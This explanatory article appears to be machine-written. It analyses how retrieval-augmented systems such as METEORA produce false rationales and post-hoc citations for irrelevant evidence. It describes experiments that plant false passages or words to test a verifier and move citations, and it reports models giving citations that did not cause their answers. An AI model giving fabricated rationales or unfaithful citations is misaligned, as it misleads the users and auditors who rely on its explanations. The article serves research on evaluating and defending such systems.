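# False rationales for irrelevant evidence in retrieval-augmented systems

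## What a selection rationale is and the ways it can be false

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer questions from documents outside its training data. A search component finds passages that may be relevant to the question, and the model writes its answer with those passages in its prompt. Developers use RAG widely in law, finance and medicine, where readers often need to trace an answer to its source.

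Some of these systems also have a language model explain why a passage should be used. This explanation, called a selection rationale, may guide the choice of a passage or justify a choice already made. A false rationale can still sound plausible, so an irrelevant passage can end up in the answer with what looks like a good reason for using it. Such a rationale is called a fabricated rationale, even if the model had nothing like an intention to deceive.

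### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into chunks, the short pieces that the system later retrieves and selects as units. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) uses windows of 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), each overlapping the next by 25 tokens. Fixed windows are fast and predictable, but they can cut an idea in half, as Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*. Contracts are especially hard to split. Wang, Zubkov and colleagues (2025) note that a clause often depends on a definition or an exception several pages away, in their paper on *ACORD*, a dataset of contract clauses that legal experts rated for relevance.

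A retriever scores chunks against the question and returns the k chunks with the highest scores. Sparse retrieval counts matching words. Dense retrieval turns the question and each chunk into vectors and compares them, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. In both cases, the score measures closeness of wording or subject.

Evidence selection comes next. This step decides which of the retrieved chunks the answering model will see or cite. In most systems a re-ranker does the job: a slower model that reorders the candidates and keeps fewer of them. The answering model then writes its reply from whatever remains. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Free RAG*, the paper that introduced a system called METEORA, write this conventional pipeline as one formula:

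g = M(q, R(q, F(q, D)))

Here D is the collection of documents, q the question, F the retriever, R the re-ranker, M the answering model and g the generated answer. The formula is evaluated from the inside out, so M can use only the chunks R keeps and what M learned in training. If R keeps the wrong chunk and drops the right one, no later step can recover the right one.

In agentic RAG, the model decides at run time whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Tang and colleagues stress that the stages stay the same and only their scheduling changes. For an auditor, this means the model may select evidence several times for one question, perhaps with a new rationale each time.

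### Where a rationale enters

A model can write a rationale before it has seen any chunks. In METEORA, for example, the model reads only the question and writes a search instruction that says what to look for and often where. For a question about the limitations of a scientific approach, Saxena and colleagues' sample prompt includes an instruction to look for sections with titles such as "Limitations" or "Threats to Validity". The system then looks for chunks that resemble the instruction.

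Query augmentation, in which a model expands or rewrites the question before retrieval, has the same risk. In one variant, the model writes a hypothetical answer and the system searches for text similar to it. Tang and colleagues observe that the retriever will match the added text whether or not the documents support it.

A rationale can also be written after retrieval, with the chunks in view. The prompt in *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) has the model reason about "how the passages lead to the answer" and then extract the useful parts. This wording presupposes that the passages do lead to the answer, although the prompt lets the model fall back on its own knowledge if none of them helps. Here the reasoning comes before the extraction, but another system might pick the chunk first and request a reason afterwards,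 and a reader could not tell the order from the finished text.

Finally, a rationale can accompany the answer as a citation, with or without reasoning. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, treat a citation that a model generates with its answer as a form of self-explanation, since it purports to show where a statement came from. Some systems add citations in a separate pass after generating the answer. Those citations may help a reader verify the answer, but they cannot show how the model reached it.

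### Four questions about one choice

People who discuss these rationales often treat four separate questions as one: whether the chunk is relevant, whether the rationale is convincing, whether it is factually consistent with the chunk, and whether it caused the system to choose the chunk.

A chunk is relevant to a user's question if it helps to answer it, and sharing the question's topic is not enough. Most RAG systems have no explicit way to tell relevant chunks from those that only share the topic, according to *Beyond Topical Similarity* (2026). In the experiments of *Less is More for RAG* (2026), better scores on standard relevance metrics did not reliably bring better answers, and the correlation could be negative when the prompt contained several passages. Human labels can also be disputed, since the annotators in the study by Wang and colleagues disagreed significantly on 21% of their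 ratings. An auditor therefore needs to state a standard for relevance before calling a chunk irrelevant.

Whether a rationale is convincing, a property that researchers who study explanations call plausibility, depends on its reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) cites studies in which people often found a model's explanations persuasive even though its prediction was wrong. It adds that expertise matters, since a layperson may accept a technical-sounding diagnosis that a doctor would reject. A reviewer with no legal training may likewise accept a false rationale about a contract clause.

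A rationale is factually consistent when the retrieved text supports what the rationale says about it. Many papers call this "faithfulness", but the word often means something else, so the definition behind each metric matters. The evaluation tool in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) defines faithfulness as the absence of claims that contradict the supplied context. The retrieval strategies scored between 0.893 and 0.902, while a run with no context scored 0.978 because there was no context to contradict.

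The remaining property, causal faithfulness, holds when the stated reason produced the choice, or the cited chunk produced the answer. Wallat and colleagues illustrate its absence with a question about the capital of Germany. A model may answer "Berlin" from its training, then cite a retrieved document that agrees. The citation is correct, but the document did not produce the answer, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. Their definition of a faithful citation requires that the source both support the answer and causally influence it. For selection rationales, the two conditions must be kept separate, because a false statement can be the real cause of a choice.

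Causation is also the hardest of the four to observe. Asking the model is a poor substitute for testing it. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B named the document most important to its decision, but removing that document changed the decision more than removing any other on only 26% of questions. The experiment concerned documents already in the prompt and did not examine selection rationales, so it applies to them by analogy. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes established measures that can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so an auditor who reports that a rationale "caused" a selection should name the test used.

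### One insurance clause and three false rationales

In an invented example, a user asks about a contract, "Is there a cap on liability?" The system selects a chunk that reads, "Each party shall maintain insurance of at least $1 million." No other clause in the contract connects insurance with liability, and the insurance section contains no cap.

The chunk is irrelevant because it doesn't show whether the contract has a cap on liability. A cap limits how much one party can recover from the other after a breach, whereas the insurance clause sets the minimum cover that each party must carry. *CUAD* (2021), a collection of more than 500 contracts labeled by legal experts, has separate categories for "Cap on Liability" and "Insurance". Wang and colleagues likewise classify the query "insurance clause" under affirmative covenants (promises to do something) and put limitation of liability in a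 separate category.

Now suppose the model justifies the selection by writing, "This clause limits liability to $1 million." This is a misdescription, because the clause does not mention liability or limit anything. Comparing the rationale with the chunk is enough to expose the error, provided the comparison considers meaning. A check that only measured similarity might well pass the pair, since both mention the same sum and concern contractual risk.

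A subtler rationale would be, "The required insurance is the liability cap." The clause does require insurance, but the link to the liability cap is false. A checker that splits the sentence into separate claims will find the claim that insurance is required supported. The chunk contains nothing about how insurance relates to liability in this contract, so a metric that looks only for contradictions will find none.

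A stricter checker could require the chunk to imply the whole rationale. It would reject this rationale, but it would also reject some good ones. For example, a chunk might limit a sponsor's payments to "the Maximum Obligation", a phrase defined in a different section. That chunk may be exactly what the user needs, although the text that proves it is elsewhere. Saxena and colleagues similarly object that filters can discard valuable material if they keep only retrieved evidence that passes a formal entailment test. The false link is also tempting because some real contracts do set the cap by reference to insurance cover. The same rationale could be true of another contract, so a checker needs the rest of the agreement to judge it.

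The last false rationale is a search instruction written before retrieval: "Caps are stated in the insurance section." A retriever that compares it with the chunks is likely to score the insurance clause highly, because both are about insurance. But the instruction makes no claim about any individual chunk, so comparing it with the chunks one by one tests nothing. A high score on a contradiction metric would mean about as little here as in the biomedical run with no context. An auditor can still test the instruction by reading the contract's insurance section and checking whether it states a cap.

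The false search instruction also caused the selection in one sense, since without it the system might never have selected the insurance clause. But it retrieved the clause because the word "insurance" was similar to the chunk, and it would have retrieved the same clause had it been true. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that the text a model writes on its way to an answer can be necessary to the computation without accurately describing it. The paper is about reasoning text, but the distinction also applies to retrieval. An audit log that shows this instruction next to the selected clause would accurately record the search but still give the user a bad reason for relying on the clause.

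The table compares the three false rationales with a contrasting case, also invented, in which the system selects a clause that actually caps liability at the fees paid. The rationale describes the clause correctly, but the model chose it only because it came first in the list.

| Rationale | Chunk relevant? | Convincing? | Consistent with the chunk? | Caused the choice? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
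| "This clause limits liability to $1 million" | No | To a reader who does not open the clause | No | Unknown without a test |
| "The required insurance is the liability cap" | No | To many non-lawyers | In part: the link has no support | Unknown without a test |
| "Caps are stated in the insurance section" | No | To many non-lawyers | No claim about a chunk to test | Yes, if the system searched with it |
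| "This clause caps liability at the fees paid" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The value in one column doesn't predict the value in another. The bottom row would satisfy a user who wanted the right clause but mislead an engineer who wanted to know how the system finds clauses. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) report a similar real case in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They pasted four words from a model's answer into an unrelated passage, and the citation moved to that passage while the answer stayed right.

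### The first statement of the failure

The name for this failure, "rationale fabrication", comes from the heading of a two-sentence appendix to the METEORA paper. Saxena and colleagues warn that a model may write "convincing-sounding but factually incorrect rationales" to justify chunks that are irrelevant to the question. They propose including measures of factual consistency in training and explicitly penalising fabricated or misleading rationales. The appendix includes no example, no count of how often such rationales occur and no test of the penalty, so it should be cited only as a warning.

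Some false rationales are also easier to penalise than others. A measure of consistency between rationale and chunk is well suited to rationales that misdescribe the chunk. But METEORA's generator sees only the question when the system is in use, so its rationales are search instructions. A developer has to decide which text these should be consistent with before penalising false ones.

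## Following a rationale through a working system: METEORA

METEORA's model writes a search instruction, which then passes through up to four more steps, and a false instruction can get through all of them. Saxena and colleagues built the system to replace re-ranking, because a re-ranker's similarity scores don't show a lawyer or an auditor why one clause ranked above another. METEORA uses its rationales first to select chunks and then to screen those chunks for planted falsehoods, so an error in a rationale can distort both the selection and the screening.

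### Writing rationales from the question alone

The rationales come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. Saxena and colleagues tuned it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one marked better than the other. In use, the model receives only the question and a prompt to write several concrete rationales, each with a different search strategy. The sample response in the paper contains ten rationales. The code example on the system's project page, *Ranking-free evidence selection for sensitive-domain RAG* (2026), requests four.

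Requiring variety encourages the model to guess. A contract may state its liability cap in one place, so a model that has to suggest ten places to look will probably name several where the cap isn't. In the sample response, which answers a question about the limitations of a scientific approach, the last rationale suggests looking for caveats about human annotation. This helps if the scientists used annotators, but the model can't know whether they did. The sample makes the suggestion conditional with the words "If any part of the work relies on human judgment", but no later step checks whether the condition holds.

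A rationale such as the invented instruction "Caps are stated in the insurance section" can thus be sensible for contracts in general but wrong about the contract at hand. At this point, METEORA has not compared the instruction with any text.

### Pairing each rationale with a chunk

Next, an encoder called SBERT turns every rationale and every chunk into a vector. METEORA pairs each rationale with the chunk that has the highest cosine similarity to it. With R for the set of rationales, E for the set of chunks and S for the similarity score, the paired chunks are:

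E_v = { argmax over e_j in E of S(r_i, e_j), for each r_i in R }

The argmax picks the highest-scoring chunk for each rationale, and the formula sets no minimum score, so every rationale gets a chunk. If a contract has no liability cap, a rationale about caps will still return the clause that most resembles one.

The score also rises with shared wording and subject matter, whether or not the rationale is true. For example, an instruction to look for caps in the insurance section shares nearly all its words with an instruction never to look for them there, so an encoder may well match both to the insurance clause.

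When several rationales match the same chunk, Saxena and colleagues treat it as a form of validation, because several lines of reasoning have led to the same text. But one model wrote all the rationales in a single call, from a single question, so their agreement is weak evidence. If three of them rest on the mistaken idea that insurance limits liability, all three will probably match the insurance clause, and their shared mistake will look like independent support for it.

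### Where the cutoff falls

Pairing treats each rationale separately. METEORA also averages the vectors of all the rationales and ranks every chunk by its similarity to that average. It then keeps every chunk above the first unusually large drop in the scores, whereas most systems would keep a fixed number from the top.

Take an invented contract with seven chunks. The system subtracts each score from the one above it to get the drop, Δ_i = s_i − s_{i+1}. It then works out how far each drop lies from the average drop μ, in units of the standard deviation σ:

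z_i = (Δ_i − μ) / σ

Here μ is about 0.042 and σ about 0.062.

| Rank | Score | Drop to the next score | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.02 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.01 | −0.51 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 2.23 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.02 | −0.35 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.01 | −0.51 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.01 | −0.51 |
| 7 | 0.57 | | |

With a threshold of 2, also invented, the system cuts after the third chunk and keeps the top three.

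Suppose those three are clauses on insurance, indemnity and dispute resolution, while the clause with the real cap scored 0.61. The cutoff keeps three wrong clauses and drops the right one, unless an individual rationale already found it during pairing. The sharp drop in scores shows only that the top three chunks resemble the average rationale much more than the rest do. Averaging gives some protection against an isolated mistake, since one false rationale in ten moves the average only a little, but none against a mistake that most of the rationales share.

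If no drop passes the threshold, METEORA cuts where the size of the drops changes most. Suppose the scores are 0.31, 0.30, 0.28, 0.24 and 0.21. The drops are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.03, and the highest z-score is only 1.34. The biggest change, 0.02, is between the second and third drops, so the system keeps two chunks. Scores this low may mean the contract doesn't address the question, but this step cannot return an empty set either.

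### Adding adjacent chunks

An optional step adds the chunks immediately before and after each selected one, because splitting a document can cut a provision in two. One bad selection can therefore bring in three irrelevant chunks. In Saxena and colleagues' tests, this step raised average recall, the share of human-labeled evidence that the system found, from 0.89 to 0.93. Precision, the share of selected chunks that humans had labeled as evidence, fell from 0.23 to 0.19.

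Expansion also complicates the audit trail, because users can trace only the chunks from the pairing step to specific rationales. The system selects chunks from the ranked list using all the rationales together, and it adds adjacent chunks because of their position in the document. The claim in *Ranking-free evidence selection for sensitive-domain RAG* that users can trace which rationale selected which chunk therefore holds only for the pairing step. Someone who sees a list of rationales next to a list of chunks may match them up in ways the system never did.

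### What the Verifier checks

Before the answering model sees the chunks, a language model called the Verifier reads them and removes suspect ones. Its prompt contains the question, the rationales, summaries of the chunks it has already read, and the chunk to judge. The Verifier should flag clear factual errors only when it is more than 90% confident. It should also look for contradictions with earlier chunks, and otherwise assume the chunk is valid.

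The prompt labels the rationales "Flagging Instructions". The Verifier judges each chunk partly by them, but the prompt doesn't tell it to check whether they are true. The insurance clause would probably pass because it is a genuine part of the contract, contradicts nothing, and fits the false instruction about the insurance section. The clause with the real cap fits that instruction less well, so the Verifier may be more likely to remove it.

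The Verifier also has little independence, because Saxena and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write the rationales, verify the chunks and answer the questions. If the model is wrong about where contracts state their caps when it writes a rationale, it may repeat the error when it verifies the chunks.

To test the Verifier, Saxena and colleagues planted false passages alongside the correct text in the documents for 30% of the question-and-answer pairs. They scored it by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The Verifier scored between 0.33 and 0.51, depending on the dataset, while a simpler defense, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, scored between 0.06 and 0.15. Still, the Verifier flagged only 26% to 49% of the planted passages. It also flagged many genuine ones. In the appendix results for CUAD, the collection of commercial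 contracts, its precision was about 0.25, so roughly three in four of the chunks it flagged were not planted.

Saxena and colleagues report that 87% of the successful flags were for "instruction" violations, and they conclude that attackers mainly try to change how the system works and seldom the facts. This is hard to accept given their own attack, for which they prompted a model to write a wrong but plausible answer and a passage of about 100 words that might mislead a reader into choosing it. The printed example contains a false claim that nobody else can see a user's job posts on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, but no commands to a model.

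More likely, the Verifier flagged passages that did not fit the rationales, since its prompt describes the rationales as instructions. If so, most of its successes depended on good rationales. The test included no deliberately false rationales, so the F1 scores provide little evidence of how the Verifier behaves when the rationales are wrong.

### Three accounts of what the model sees

During training, the rationale generator receives the question q and the correct evidence e*, and learns π(r | q, e*), the probability of a rationale r given both. In use, it receives only the question and generates rationales from π(r | q). Saxena and colleagues expect it to learn good patterns of reasoning during training and apply them to new questions. Something useful did carry over, since average recall rose from 0.88 to 0.93 with DPO.

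The change of inputs could also encourage false rationales. Saxena and colleagues credit DPO with making rationales more specific, which is easy when the evidence is in the prompt. When the evidence is missing, a model that still writes specific instructions has to take the details from its memory of similar documents, and it might name a section that the contract doesn't have. This is conjecture, because the experiments did not compare the truth of rationales before and after training.

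The theory in the paper's appendix describes yet another arrangement:

π(e, r | q) = π(e | q) · π(r | q, e)

The first factor is the probability that the model chooses chunk e for the question, and the second is the probability that it writes rationale r once it has that chunk. Here the model chooses first and explains afterwards. Saxena and colleagues describe the process similarly in their lay summary for ICML, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, saying that METEORA evaluates each piece of retrieved evidence and "asks for a reason why".

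The appendix's warning about rationale fabrication applies more to this theory than to the system Saxena and colleagues tested. A model that selects chunks before justifying them could easily write a false justification for an irrelevant one. For example, it could write "This clause limits liability to $1 million" about the insurance clause. The deployed generator doesn't see the clauses, so it can't misdescribe them. Its search instructions become justifications only when someone displays them next to the chunks they were used to find. Saxena and colleagues present their own examples this way, listing the search instructions under a heading about why the evidence was selected.

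### What the experiments measured

Saxena and colleagues tested METEORA on six datasets in which experts had marked the passages that answer each question. The recall and precision figures below include the adjacent chunks.

| Dataset | Documents | Questions | Average chunks selected | Recall | Precision | Verifier F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ContractNLI | 95 non-disclosure agreements | 946 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
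| PrivacyQA | 7 privacy policies | 194 | 6 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| CUAD | 462 commercial contracts | 4,042 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| MAUD | 150 merger agreements | 1,676 | 33 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| FinQA | 2,789 extracts from financial reports | 8,281 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| QASPER | 1,585 papers on language processing | 5,049 | 8 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.44 |

METEORA's average recall was 0.93 and its average precision 0.19. Without DPO, the figures were 0.88 and 0.18. The strongest conventional re-ranker reached an average recall of 0.82 when allowed the same number of chunks, so METEORA had more than half of its recall advantage before any preference training. The advantage was largest on MAUD, whose merger agreements average about 350,000 tokens, and absent on FinQA, whose extracts average about 700.

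The two headline improvements come from different configurations. The 13.41% gain in recall was measured with adjacent chunks included, and the 21.05% gain in precision was measured without them, as the abstract mentions. With the chunks included, METEORA's precision only equals that of the best baseline.

The claim of an 80% reduction in evidence also depends heavily on one dataset. To match METEORA's recall, a conventional SBERT re-ranker needed about five times as many chunks on average. The ratio was more than 21 on ContractNLI but ranged from 0.9 to 2.33 on the other five datasets.

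A precision of 0.19 means that about four in five of the chunks METEORA selected were not among the passages the experts had marked. Some of these chunks may still have helped, and precision is necessarily low when a system selects many chunks but few are marked. For example, if a question has one marked chunk and the system selects 33, precision cannot exceed 0.03. The baselines' precision was no higher. Still, a false rationale could have supplied a reason for many of METEORA's selections.

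None of these figures measures how often that happened. A false rationale whose wording happens to lead to the right chunk raises recall as much as a true one would. The reported 33.34% improvement in answer accuracy is based on judgments by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which marked each answer correct or incorrect but did not score the rationales for truth.

The human evaluation came closest to testing the explanations. The evaluators' agreement with the ground truth was 86%, and their confidence was 3.64 out of 5. Saxena and colleagues take this to confirm "genuine interpretability".

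The result suggests that people could work with METEORA's output, but nobody in the study counted how many rationales were false. Annotators' confidence measures how convincing they found the material, and a fabricated rationale can be convincing. Their agreement about evidence doesn't show that the rationales were true either, because an annotator can recognize the right clause even when the rationale beside it is false.

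### Two questions about one contract

Saxena and colleagues present one successful answer and one failure, both about a marketing agreement between Birch First Global Investments and Mount Knowledge Holdings. In the successful case, the question is which law governs the contract. One rationale is to look for provisions on jurisdiction or applicable law, especially in clauses on dispute resolution or choice of law. The other is to check "Assignment/Change of Control" sections for mentions of governing law. METEORA selects a clause that names the law of Nevada, and the answer is correct.

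The advice about assignment sections is odd because such sections deal with whether a party may transfer the contract and what happens if a company changes hands. A drafter could put a governing-law sentence there, but it isn't an obvious place to look, and the selected clause as printed mentions neither transfers nor changes of ownership. The example doesn't show which rationale found the clause. The odd rationale may have led to the same clause through the words "governing law", or to a different chunk that the example leaves out. GPT-4o's comment as the judge was nevertheless favorable, citing the "clear alignment between rationale, context, and final output". A reader who trusted that comment would have a poor guide to finding governing-law clauses.

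In the failed case, the question is whether the contract caps liability, and the rationales are much better. They recommend looking for clauses that state a maximum, searching for phrases such as "shall not exceed", and checking near the sections on dispute resolution or indemnification. The right clause limits the company's liability to the fees paid under the agreement and contains the phrase "shall not exceed", but the example lists it as "not selected".

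The generated answer then quotes it, saying that the contract has no clear cap but that under paragraph 15 the company's liability "shall not exceed the fees". The phrase "shall not exceed" could have come from the rationale, but "the fees" and the paragraph number could not. Perhaps the label is wrong, or another selected chunk contained part of the same clause. The answering model might also have memorized the contract during training. Saxena and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy or print the chunks that METEORA did select.

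Without those missing chunks, a reader can't connect any rationale to a mistake. This weakens the claim by Saxena and colleagues that the failure shows transparent error tracing, in which the rationales help explain why METEORA chose the wrong evidence. The failure is also a poor example of rationale fabrication, because all three instructions are reasonable and the second is exactly right. The more doubtful rationale belongs to the successful answer, so an auditor who examined only wrong answers would have missed it.

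### An unfinished connection to the Verifier

In the 2025 preprint, the heading above the warning reads "Rationale Fabrication - Connect this to Verifier". The last four words look like a note from the authors to themselves, and so does the next heading, which begins "Question from the reviewer". The final version drops "Connect this to Verifier" but keeps the warning and the proposed penalty.

Saxena and colleagues report no such penalty in their training. They marked a rationale as better if it led to the correct evidence, whatever else it claimed. Their appendix lists factual consistency with the evidence as a possible measure of a rationale's quality, along with coherence, specificity and human judgment, but they didn't use it in their experiments.

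Adding a line to the prompt would not be enough to connect the warning to the Verifier, which currently accepts the rationale without checking it and judges the chunk. To catch a fabricated rationale, the Verifier would have to treat it as a claim and look for text that supports it. When the claim is about a whole section, the current prompt doesn't include enough text for this check, because it supplies one chunk at a time with short summaries of the chunks before it.

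## Testing whether a system gives false reasons for its evidence

Saxena and colleagues didn't test whether METEORA's rationales were true. An auditor can test such rationales by having people mark the relevant passages and comparing their marks with the evidence the model offers. The auditor can also change the evidence, or the reason, and see whether the model's choice changes.

Each test can reveal something the other misses. Suppose a selector picks the insurance clause for the question about a liability cap and writes, "This clause limits liability to $1 million." A lawyer's marks would show that the clause is irrelevant, but not whether the dollar amount led the selector to pick it. Deleting the amount and running the selector again might show that it did, but wouldn't show that the rationale is false.

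The experiments below studied relevance judgments, citations, and choices between candidates, which are closely related to selection rationales. None tested a system that writes rationales for retrieved chunks, so their figures don't measure how often such a system fabricates rationales.

### Comparing a model's evidence with human marking

*LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) used human judgments from INEX, which ran competitions in retrieving parts of documents. In 2009 and 2010, INEX assessors read Wikipedia articles that the competing systems had retrieved, and highlighted "all, and only, relevant text" for each query. They found 10,329 relevant articles for 120 queries. Because the assessors marked passages as well as whole articles, Saha and colleagues could check whether a model could point to the right part of an article.

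Saha and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model METEORA uses, and two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. Each model first read a query and an article and judged whether the article was relevant. To get irrelevant articles, the researchers merged the competitors' rankings into one list and sampled articles that the assessors had rejected. The table shows the share of correct judgments, with the 2009 figure before the 2010 one.

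| Model | Relevant articles | Irrelevant, ranks 1–100 | Irrelevant, ranks 700–800 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90%, 94% | 30%, 30% | 48%, 46% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61%, 72% | 78%, 80% | 88%, 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57%, 64% | 81%, 83% | 90%, 90% |

Llama accepted about 70% of the irrelevant articles from the top 100. These articles matter most for RAG because a selector receives only what a retriever has ranked highly. If a system asks for a reason whenever the model accepts a passage, the model could fabricate a rationale each time it makes this mistake. The OpenAI models made the opposite mistake more often, rejecting between 28% and 43% of the relevant articles. An auditor who tested only relevant articles would have ranked Llama first.

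Shared vocabulary explains little of Llama's leniency. Among the irrelevant articles in the top 100, the correlation between Llama's estimate of relevance and a standard word-matching score was only 0.26 for 2009 and 0.28 for 2010, so a filter for superficial word overlap would miss many of the false acceptances. Newer evidence from *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese search dataset, also suggests leniency, since every language model gave fewer "irrelevant" labels than any human annotator did. Not all models are lenient, as the two OpenAI models show, so an auditor has to measure the model in use.

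Saha and colleagues then showed Llama and GPT-4.1-mini six examples and asked them to copy out the relevant parts of each relevant article. They treated these excerpts as rationales and measured the excerpts' precision and recall against the human highlighting, character by character. Across three sets of examples and both years, Llama's precision was 0.46 to 0.56 and its recall 0.60 to 0.71. GPT-4.1-mini did better, with precision of 0.53 to 0.62 and recall of 0.67 to 0.84. Still, more than a third of the text it offered as evidence had not been highlighted by the assessors.

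The recall figures make both models look better than they are, because a model can raise its recall by copying more. With one set of examples, Llama copied more than half of the article in 81% of the 2009 cases. Copying the whole article would give perfect recall and precision equal to the proportion of the article that was relevant. This baseline is especially important for short chunks. If relevant text fills 60% of a chunk, a model that always copies the entire chunk scores 0.60 on precision without distinguishing relevant text from irrelevant text.

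Both models did worse when the relevant text was a small part of a long article or was spread across several places. In one comparison, GPT-4.1-mini's precision was 0.62 when the assessors had highlighted a single passage and 0.50 when they had highlighted several. It also sometimes replied that a relevant article contained no relevant information. In the 2009 collection, it did this 19 times with one set of examples and 340 times with another, so changing the prompt could considerably alter an audit's results.

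In the excerpt experiment, Saha and colleagues requested excerpts only from relevant articles, so they don't report what the models would have offered as evidence from the irrelevant articles they accepted. This limits what the experiment shows about fabricated rationales, as does its use of copied excerpts, which can't misdescribe their source in the way a written rationale can. The relevance judgment and the excerpt also came from separate prompts, so a good excerpt shows that the model could find the right passage, but not that the passage led it to accept the article. Some of the mismatch may also reflect human disagreement, but little information survives about how often INEX assessors agreed with one another.

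### Planting words to move a citation

Finding out what a model relied on requires changing its input. Wallat and colleagues derived two checks from their definition of a faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, the model should change its answer or find support elsewhere. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should too. Their planting probe, from December 2024, applies the second check.

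The experiment used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite sources. The questions came from Natural Questions (NQ), a collection of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. After the model answered, the researchers took a short cited statement from its answer, typically two to four tokens long, and added it to a different document. Then they asked the question again. The model cited the altered document for that statement in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

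These percentages cover only the answers in which the old statement reappeared, which it did in 63% to 70% of cases. Wallat and colleagues also had no comparison run without the planted words, so they couldn't say how many of the citations those words had caused.

Khan and Bhuyan added that comparison in September 2026, using a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave it five retrieved passages and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each cited sentence, they took the four consecutive words with the most characters and appended them to a passage the sentence didn't cite. They reran the prompt with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, so identical prompts should produce identical answers. They then found the sentence in the new answer that best matched the original and checked which passage it cited.

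One question was who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited passage 1, from an article about Ledger that mentions the role. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4, the plot summary of an episode of a Batman television series. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the prompt.

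To isolate the effect of the planted words, they subtracted the rate without them from the rate with them:

attributable rate = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

Both terms give the probability that the model cites the passage chosen for planting. On NQ, the model cited that passage for 52 of 371 sentences when the words were planted and for none when they weren't, a rate of 14.0%. The rate was 9.1% on QAMPARI and 14.8% on HAGRID, two other collections of questions about Wikipedia. It was only 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses web text and has longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan can't say which of these two differences explains the lower rate. A developer working with contracts or medical records would need to measure the rate on those documents.

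The control rate had to be zero in this version of the probe, because removing the four words restores the original prompt, and the original answer didn't cite that passage for that sentence. In another version, Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, then counted citations to it anywhere in the new answer. Without the planted words, the model cited the passage every time, because they had selected only passages that the answer already cited. The raw rates of 79% to 90% with the words planted therefore weren't evidence of post-rationalization, although they would have suggested a severe problem without the control.

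On NQ, for example, the model cited the passage in 58 of 69 cases with the planted words and in all 69 without them, a difference of −15.9 percentage points. The difference was also negative on the other three datasets. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the same cases gave positive rates of 10.6% to 19.7%, although only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. An auditor therefore needs both a control and a precise definition of what counts as a changed citation.

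The control also showed a problem with counting only the answers in which the planted words reappear. Even with nothing planted, those words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers, because the model had written them in the first place.

### What a moved citation means

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that some of the moved citations may be reasonable, since a model told to answer only from the passages might cite the altered passage because it now contains the planted words. This explanation is weak in the Heath Ledger case, because "Heath Ledger plays the" doesn't name a role. It would be stronger if the planted words were "Berlin is Germany's capital", which is a complete fact in four words. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often the planted words made the altered passage a legitimate source. They also always put the words at the end of the passage, so position may have contributed to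 the effect.

A moved citation also doesn't prove that the answer came from the model's memory. The model might have taken the answer from the article about Ledger and then chosen its citation by matching words. Either way, the citation would not reliably show where the answer came from.

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same questions with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one. They copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's tendency to begin a citation. That tendency depended heavily on whether the same entity, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal state as it wrote the answer mattered less than they had expected. They suggest that a separate process, running alongside the writing of the answer, may determine the citation. This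 supports the word-matching interpretation of the planting probe, although the evidence is from one small model and mainly from questions about single facts.

### Citations after training on outcome rewards

An outcome reward depends only on the final result, so it might improve answers without improving the evidence cited for them. Khan and Bhuyan tested this on three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. The agents' developers had trained all three from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, with rewards based mainly on whether the final answer was correct. R-Search also received rewards for steps in its search. The table shows how many percentage points each agent's attributable rate differed from the base model's. A negative number means the planted words moved fewer citations than in the base model.

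| Dataset | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NQ | −1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| QAMPARI | +4.3 | −1.6 | +3.1 |
| HAGRID | −0.9 | −1.2 | +3.8 |
| RAGTruth | +1.3 | +0.8 | +3.0 |

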